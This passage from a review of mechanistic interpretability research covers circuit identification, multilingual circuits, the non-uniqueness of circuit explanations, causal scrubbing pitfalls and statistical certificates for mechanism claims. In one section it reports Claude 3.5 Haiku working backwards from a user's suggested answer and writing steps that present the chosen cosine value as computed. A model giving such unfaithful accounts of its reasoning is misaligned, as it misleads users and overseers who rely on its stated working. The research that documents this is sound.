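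The reflexive mechanism needs extra support because "pie" is also the other prompt's own answer, so a swap that only carried over a finished answer would have the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a further experiment to rule this out. The model's structure also gives a reason to expect such a mechanism. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea" and can't later add information about the tea to the position of "Tim". A search for a name marked with "tea" would therefore find nothing when the question is "Who loves tea?"

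A causal model that combines all three mechanisms predicted the network's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, and leaving out any of the three made it less accurate. The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The earlier studies that found only the positional mechanism were right about their own inputs, but several used lists of only two or three pairs, in which every item is at or near an end.

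### Other languages and images

Translating a question changes nearly all of its words but not its answer. Franco and colleagues translated indirect object sentences into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, and in Gemma 2 2B. Both models used mostly the same heads and MLP blocks in all four languages, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. The circuits in Gemma grouped by language, while those in mGPT grouped first by name order and then by language, so some of mGPT's signals must be shared across languages.

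Circuits for related languages were more alike. In mGPT, the average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how much their syntax differs, and Gemma's results were similar. Franco and colleagues call this suggestive because four languages give only six pairs to compare.

They also found a case where putting an English sentence before its French translation changes how the model reaches a word. After the French for "Mary gave me a book and a", Gemma gives "carte" (card) a probability of about 8%. If the same French words follow the English sentence ending in "a book and a card", the probability rises to 99%. The longer prompt allows the model to translate a word it has already seen. Two attention heads attend from the French article to the English word "card" and raise the probability of "carte".

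Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and built an attribution graph for each prompt. All three graphs contained the same sparse features for smallness, opposites and largeness, while other features varied with the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. This consistent effect is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in features alone.

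The two findings are compatible. Franco and colleagues describe the signals that direct attention, and these signals may depend on each language's grammar. Attribution graphs show mainly what the MLP blocks compute. The models also differ in size, and Lindsey and colleagues found less sharing between languages in a smaller model than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Models seem to share fewer mechanisms between text and images. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares how models that accept both carry out the same task in each form, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list. The two circuits for a task had few components in common, although their functions were fairly similar. They differed mostly in how they processed the positions that hold the image or the text. Image representations came to resemble text representations only in later layers. Moving these later representations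 back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text.

### Written working that looks the same

A language model can write out similar reasoning for two problems but compute the answers differently. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku problems in which it had to find a number, multiply it by 5 and round down. When the number was the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed that the model computed the root, as it said in its written steps.

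In another problem, the number was the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot easily compute. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, and asked the model to check. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times this was 4. In the graph, however, the 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a value that would produce it. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.76, and five times this, rounded down, is 3.

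Both written solutions contain the number 0.8 and the same multiplication, so a reader could not tell from the steps alone that one value was calculated and the other chosen to fit the hint. A simple check is to change the answer suggested in the hint. If the written value of the cosine changes too, the model did not get it from the angle. These individual examples show that the model can choose a value to fit a suggested answer, but not how often it does.

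### How far the findings reach

Most of these results come from models that are small or old by current standards, such as GPT-2 small from 2019 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. But two findings extend to fairly large open models. The three mechanisms for lists appear in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and ablating the arithmetic rules had similar effects in Llama3-70B.

Other findings become less clear as models grow. The sharp division by name order in GPT-2 small is mostly absent in Gemma 2 2B, and fewer of Gemma's signals have a recognisable meaning. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the series, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affect the answer attend to neither name. Larger models may use more mechanisms for one task, or their mechanisms may be harder to describe with methods developed on small models. The present evidence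 does not distinguish these possibilities.

The studies are also limited by their prompts. Most use short sentences built from templates, and several analyse only prompts that the model completes correctly. If a model uses a less reliable mechanism for some inputs, leaving out its mistakes removes many of the cases where that mechanism would be easiest to notice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues went furthest beyond templates by placing their lists within longer passages of open-ended text, where their combined model of the three mechanisms still worked.

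## When two explanations describe the same computation

Wang and colleagues described one circuit for indirect object sentences in GPT-2 small, and Franco and colleagues later found two clusters of circuits, one for each name order. Both descriptions can be right, because the later one includes more detail. But explanations can also differ only because researchers searched differently, and researchers may then mistake two descriptions of one mechanism for two mechanisms. They can also make the opposite error, concluding that the network treats two inputs alike because one description fits both, when that description is loose enough to fit two different mechanisms.

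A small network shows how these errors arise. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). It computes

h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), h3 = ReLU(a − b), h4 = ReLU(b − a)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + h3 + h4

and answers "yes" if y is at least 1.

| Input (a, b) | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h1 − 2·h2 | h3 + h4 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
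| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair h1 and h2 gives the right answers on its own, and so does the pair h3 and h4. Two researchers could therefore find circuits that share no hidden units but each reproduce all of the network's answers. One would explain the network as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and the other as "a without b, or b without a". If one had studied only (1, 0) and the other only (0, 1), they might conclude that the network uses a different mechanism for each input, when it actually runs both circuits on every input.

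### Counting the explanations of a small network

An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the available evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual standards for circuits and algorithms guarantee this. They trained a network small enough that they could try every circuit, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right when run without the rest of the network.

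They then looked for ways to interpret these circuits as logic gates such as AND and OR. A neuron can stand for a gate if its activations fall into two separate ranges, one for 0 and one for 1, and if the values of the neurons before it determine the gate's value. In the four-unit network above, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Grouping 1 with 2 makes h1 an OR gate, and grouping 1 with 0 makes it an AND gate. Both readings work if the circuit includes all four units. If it includes only h1 and h2, the AND reading fails, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) would then have the same internal values but different answers. The 85 trained circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each.

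Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues did this with the two explanations of XOR given above, accepting a match only if every interchange intervention gave the output that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so passing every intervention did not narrow the explanation to one algorithm or one place in the network.

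The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so models that learn many tasks may be somewhat less ambiguous. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones was also ambiguous, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

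These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. They found that preferring simpler explanations, such as smaller circuits, did not narrow the set to one. They add that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But the ambiguity is a problem for comparing inputs. If each of two inputs has thousands of valid explanations, a researcher can make the inputs look alike or different just by choosing which explanations to compare.

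### Circuits with almost no edges in common

Language models are too large for anyone to try every circuit, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this mainly in GPT-2 small. Their circuits have to work when every other edge carries zero, instead of its value on a corrupted prompt. They call such a stand-alone circuit a sheaf. To find one, they use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, with the loss

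L = L_fidelity + λs·L_sparsity + λc·L_completeness + λo·L_overlap

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalises large circuits. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the edges outside it can do the task on their own. The overlap term, which is new, penalises edges that an earlier circuit contains.

For indirect object identification, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they had only 96 edges in common, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies between 91% and 100% overlapped by 5% to 11%. Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes as the indirect object circuits would share about 46 edges, an index of 1.9%. The real circuits share about twice as many, though still very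 few.

This greatly weakens low overlap as evidence that two mechanisms differ. If two searches on the same sentences can return circuits that overlap by only 4%, then a 4% overlap between the circuits for two kinds of sentence is no evidence that the model treats them differently. The overlap penalty does not explain all of this variety. Twenty searches without the penalty, differing only in their random starting points, found circuits with an average of 987 edges, and only 20 edges were in every circuit. Comparisons between inputs therefore need the overlap between repeated searches on the same inputs as a baseline, in addition to the overlap between unrelated tasks.

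Other search methods also gave unstable results. ACDC goes through edges one at a time and removes each edge whose removal hardly changes the output. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from it by changing the order in which it visited the heads of a layer. With single-slope attribution, changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit.

Chen and colleagues found less variety among circuits when they applied a stricter test, using a third method, Edge Pruning, with two targets. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the lowest overlap between any two was 0.064. When they had to match the model's probabilities for all words, it was 0.340. The stricter circuits were larger, with about 500 edges instead of 320, but random sets of 500 edges would still overlap by less than 0.01. Many of the alternative circuits therefore match the model's answer but little else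 about its output.

Chen and colleagues conclude that, unlike backup heads, the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their experiments show that many sets of edges in the model can do the task alone, but this is weaker evidence that the full model uses them. For example, removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share are essential, or the roughly 30,000 other edges disrupt the second circuit once the first is gone.

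Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. If the effects of individual edges on the output roughly add up, the number of subsets of edges grows so fast with the size of the network that some very different subsets must have nearly the same total effect. Many of these subsets give the same answer, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one by some margin. The argument applies to large networks in general, and it shows that many circuits will pass a test that runs them in isolation, whether or not the full network computes its answer that way.

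### Three edges that choose the right name

The 20 circuits found for indirect object identification with the overlap penalty all shared 11 edges. Chen and colleagues see such a small intersection as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Just three edges reached 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

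Head 10.7 may explain how three edges can find the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the part of the head that directs attention receives nothing from the sentence, so the head should attend to all words about equally. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's only once, leaving the right name ahead. In the full model, the same head attends mostly to the right name and lowers its logit. If this reading is correct, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model does not use.

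The three edges still matter in the full model. Removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred the three edges from a new search, the search found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. However, when they searched separately for each name order, they found small circuits that worked well without these edges. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small selects the name differently for the two orders. A search on mixed sentences has to find one circuit for both orders, so edges can look essential to the whole task even though neither kind of sentence needs them.

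### When scrubbing accepts two explanations

An explanation can also be so loose that it fits two different computations. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test that catches some of these cases. In this test, a hypothesis about a network specifies which activations can be swapped without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose that, under the hypothesis, some part of the network only detects whether a number is at least 3. The experimenter can then replace that part's activation on an input containing 5 with its activation on an input containing 8, but not on one containing 2. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input. The experimenter makes all the allowed swaps together, and if the network's loss rises, the hypothesis is wrong.

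*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) applied the test to small programs with known steps. One program added four digits from left to right, as ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3, and the paper tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Swapping x0 and x1 in the hypothesis did not raise the loss, since both versions describe the same steps. Other orders had a higher loss, which rose with the number of additions they got wrong. All 24 hypotheses give the same final sum, so scrubbing can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs.

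Scrubbing failed on another program, which takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x0 < 1/x1. The hypothesis was that the program checks whether x0 > x1. These two checks always give the same answer for positive numbers, but only the program calculates reciprocals. To explain why scrubbing accepts both accounts, Palumbo and colleagues match the program's 1/x0 to x0 in the hypothesis, and 1/x1 to x1.

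On the input (2, 5), the program holds the values 0.5 and 0.2. Under the hypothesis, the experimenter can replace the first value with its value on any other input where x0 is 2, such as (2, 7). That value is also 0.5, so the swap changes nothing. No other allowed swap changes anything either, so the loss stays at zero. Interchange interventions also do not reveal the difference. If the experimenter takes the first value from (8, 3), the program checks whether 1/8 < 1/5, and the hypothesis predicts the result of 8 > 5. Both are true, and the two comparisons always agree because taking reciprocals reverses the order of positive numbers.

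Palumbo and colleagues also check the values inside the program, which requires a map from its activations to the quantities in the hypothesis and another map back. If any map is allowed, the false hypothesis still passes, because the map can take the reciprocal and turn 0.5 back into 2. The map then performs the step missing from the explanation. If only linear maps of the form m·v + c are allowed, turning 1 into 1 and 0.5 into 2 requires m = −2 and c = 3. That map turns 0.25 into 2.5 instead of 4. A straight line meets the curve of reciprocals at no more than two points, so a linear map can recover at most two of the nine digits. The true account passes because it needs no conversion.

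Allowing only linear maps can also make the test reject a correct explanation. If a network represents the numbers on a clock as points on a circle, no linear map can recover the number from the point. The test's judgment that two explanations differ therefore depends partly on an assumption about how networks store information.

Whether scrubbing can tell two explanations apart also depends on how specific they are. Scheurer and colleagues regard "x0 > x1" as true but unspecific, because it describes the result of several steps without listing them. In the discussion of their post, one of the method's developers points out that scrubbing can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis breaks the sorting down into steps. Unusual inputs can also help separate explanations. For x0 = −1 and x1 = 2, the program outputs "true" because −1 < 0.5, but "x0 > x1" is false.

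Scheurer and colleagues found a more serious failure: scrubbing accepts hypotheses whose outputs differ from the program's, because the test compares average losses. If the loss on two inputs is 0 and 1 before the swaps and 1 and 0 afterwards, the average stays at 0.5. A commenter suggested averaging the size of the change on each input instead, which gives 1 in this example. That measure would also be better for comparing inputs.

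### Comparing implementations

Sun and Toneva compare networks without describing them, which avoids the problem of choosing a description. They count two interpretations as equivalent when both have exactly the same implementations. The two explanations of XOR are different because a network with only h1 and h2 implements "at least one, but not both", but nothing in it represents "a without b". The two ways of writing the first addition, x0 + x1 and x1 + x0, are equivalent because any network that computes one also computes the other.

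Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use a sample. For two networks A and B, each round of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Create variants of A by altering or removing components outside its circuit, and do the same for B. These changes should leave each network's interpretation intact.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one network into those of another.
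3. Check whether A is closer to its own variant than to B, and whether B is closer to its own variant than to A. Add one to a count s each time the answer is yes.

After n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B share an interpretation, each network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If the network's own variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. In the test on hand-written programs, the average score between different sorting programs was 0.43, which means the network's own variant was closer about 79% of the time. The score between sorting and counting programs was 0.01, which corresponds to 99.5%.

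Sun and Toneva also compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on indirect object sentences. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. If two models share an interpretation, researchers can study the smaller one and apply the result to the larger one.

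Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 processes different inputs. Some inputs were lists such as "tree: noun; run: verb", which the model continues with a part of speech. The others were ordinary sentences, grouped by the kind of token that comes next. The score between the two tasks was 0.48 across all tokens. It was about the same for articles and prepositions, but clearly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and punctuation that ends a sentence. Sun and Toneva had expected this, because predicting these tokens depends mostly on grammar. The result suggests that GPT-2's processing is more similar to its part-of-speech processing when it predicts the end of a sentence than when it predicts most other text.

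The score of 0.48 is higher than the score between different sorting programs, which do the same task, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare. Nor does 0.48 mean that the tasks are about half the same. To use the algorithm, the experimenter must also know which components are outside the circuit. If a model has several valid circuits, the choice among them affects which variants the experimenter creates and may affect the score.

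### What it costs to certify a claim

Even a well-chosen test uses a limited number of inputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many trials an experimenter needs to establish a claim about a mechanism, such as "these three heads carry the choice of name more than 90% of the time". They call a rule for when to assert such a claim a certificate if the probability of asserting it when it is false is at most α, whatever the true mechanism is.

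The cost depends on the closest rival, meaning the mechanism that makes the claim false but is hardest to distinguish from the true one. For each possible experiment a, let P_a be the probabilities of its outcomes under the true mechanism and Q_a the probabilities under a rival. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P_a ‖ Q_a) measures how strongly an average outcome favours the truth over the rival. If the experimenter spends a share w_a of the trials on experiment a, the information distance is

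D* = max over w, min over rivals of Σ w_a · KL(P_a ‖ Q_a)

If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, this is 3.0/0.1, or about 30 trials.

The distance is often much smaller in practice. Suppose the claim is that swapping the outputs of certain heads changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, D* is about 0.017 and the minimum is about 180 trials, but at 92%, D* falls to about 0.0024 and the minimum rises to about 1,260. The minimum number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, as He and colleagues show.

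They also constructed a pair of systems for which behaviour gives a D* of exactly zero. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, and the other is a simple chain. Both have the same output probabilities for every input when the output is read, so no number of such readings can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for the true system after about 17 trials. In another network with two hidden units, recordings were not enough because the data depended only on the product of the two units' reliabilities. The experimenter had to set one of the units directly to distinguish the possible networks.

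### Circuits of different sizes behind equal accuracy

He and colleagues applied their method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, trained the same way except for the random seed. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of attention heads that carries the choice of name. To test a set, they replaced its outputs at the last word with its outputs from a sentence with a different answer. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other sentence's answer.

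All six models answered correctly at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads to redirect the answer more than 90% of the time, while the other five models needed two each. In each of those five, exactly one of all the possible pairs of the 144 heads was enough. The circuits of Chen and colleagues were far from unique, but they only had to work alone. Here, the heads have to redirect the answer while the rest of the model keeps running, which tests more directly what the model normally uses. However, the result covers only the last step and does not show how earlier heads determine which name to choose.

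The number of heads can change without much change in the mechanism. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, some of the five models needed three heads and others needed two. During the second half of one model's training, the number went from two to three and back. A set of heads whose success rate moves from 94.9% to 95.1% crosses the threshold even though it works almost as before. A difference between two and three heads is therefore weak evidence of different algorithms.

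He and colleagues then tested claims about seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the experiment, they recorded each claim and the range of interventions they expected to need to test it. Of 223 claims that some set of at most k heads was sufficient, they certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. In 89% of these cases, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

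Showing that a small set of heads is sufficient takes much less computation than showing that no smaller set is, because the first requires only one set that works and the second requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing every single head in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. He and colleagues established both claims, and therefore the exact circuit size, in 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. For example, three models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

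Ordinary estimates are less reliable than these certificates. When He and colleagues measured success rates on 100 prompts and accepted any claim that appeared true, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted such claims 16% of the time. But a certificate establishes only the claim it tests. The heads in a certified set may pass on the name itself or its position, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

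### From comparing models to comparing inputs

Most of these results are not about two inputs. They compare explanations of one network or compare one network with another.

| Work | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Explanation | Network and inputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Circuit | Model and task |
| Scheurer and colleagues, Palumbo and colleagues | Hypothesis | Program and inputs |
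| Sun and Toneva, sorting programs and model families | Network | Task |
| Sun and Toneva, kinds of token | Inputs and task | Network |
| He and colleagues | Network | Task |

Two inputs to the same network are easier to compare than two networks, because an experimenter can move an activation from one input's run to the other's. Two networks can differ in every weight, so an experimenter cannot simply move activations between them. But explanations can still be ambiguous even when the network and the inputs are both fixed.

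Sun and Toneva's comparison suggests a way to account for unstable search results, which is to repeat the search several times for each kind of sentence. Suppose circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of sentence overlap by 0.30 on average. If circuits for different kinds also overlap by 0.30, the low value is no reason to think the mechanisms differ. If they overlap by only 0.10, instability alone doesn't explain the difference, and the kind of sentence also affects which circuit the search finds. Every search should use the same number of sentences and the same mixture of names and wordings, since these can also change the circuit.

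The formula for the minimum number of trials also applies when a claim covers more than one kind of input. Suppose the claim is that the same heads carry the name in more than 90% of cases for both name orders. The claim is false if it fails for either order, so the experimenter has to test both and add the two minimums. With true rates of 95% for one order and 92% for the other, the total is about 180 + 1,260 = 1,440 trials. Testing a mixture of both orders would take fewer trials but could hide a failure. If the rates were 99% and 85%, the average would be 92%, although the claim is false for the second order.

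A failed search for a shared mechanism is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Researchers can show that two kinds of input share a small set of attention heads by finding one set that works for both, but to show that no such set exists, they would have to rule out every candidate.

### Testing two explanations together

One way to test whether two explanations describe the same computation is to check whether each predicts the results of interventions not used to find it. The researcher who explains the four-unit XOR network by h1 and h2 can predict what happens when these units take their values from another input, and the researcher who relies on h3 and h4 can do the same.

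If (1, 0) is the base and h1 and h2 take their values from (1, 1), the network computes 2 − 2 + 1 + 0 = 1 and outputs "yes". The explanation based on h1 and h2 predicts "no", because these units now represent two inputs of 1. The explanation based on h3 and h4 predicts "yes", because its units have not changed. If h3 and h4 take their values from (1, 1) instead, the network again outputs "yes", but the explanation based on h3 and h4 wrongly predicts "no". Across all 16 combinations of base and source for either pair of units, each explanation is right 12 times. An explanation that includes both routes, and predicts "yes" if at least one of them gives "yes", is right all 16 times.

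The two explanations predict different outputs only when the base and the source have different answers, which is half of the combinations. Experimenters should therefore work out in advance where the predictions differ and concentrate on those cases. They should also score each input separately, so that successes on one kind of input do not make up for failures on another.

Removing components tests whether two circuits are separate routes. Without h1 and h2, the network still gives the right answers through h3 and h4, so the two circuits are separate. If one circuit consisted of attention heads and the other of sparse features inside those heads, removing either should disable both. In a language model, backup components can hide this effect, so experimenters should also remove both circuits at once.

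Testing a network on inputs outside the usual range can distinguish between explanations without changing the network. The circuit made of h1 and h2 agrees with the circuit made of h3 and h4 on every input the network was designed for. On (0.5, 0.5), however, h1 and h2 give a total of 1 and the answer "yes", while h3 and h4 give 0 and the answer "no".

When one explanation is just a less detailed version of the other, a fixed rule should turn each value in the detailed explanation into a value in the simpler one, for example by merging 1 and 2 into "at least 1". The experimenter should choose the rule using some of the inputs and test it on the rest. The rule should also be simple, because a complicated enough rule could do part of the computation itself, as the map that took reciprocals did.

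When two explanations cover different kinds of input, the most direct test is to swap values between the kinds. Suppose a researcher proposes that a model follows the same procedure whether the right name comes first or second in a sentence, and that certain heads in this procedure pass on the position of the repeated name. Moving those heads' outputs from either kind of sentence to the other should then change the answer to the name that the procedure predicts. The same swap between two sentences of one kind is the control. If the swap works within each kind but not between them, the heads may still do the same job for both, but the rest of the model cannot use their outputs from the two kinds interchangeably.
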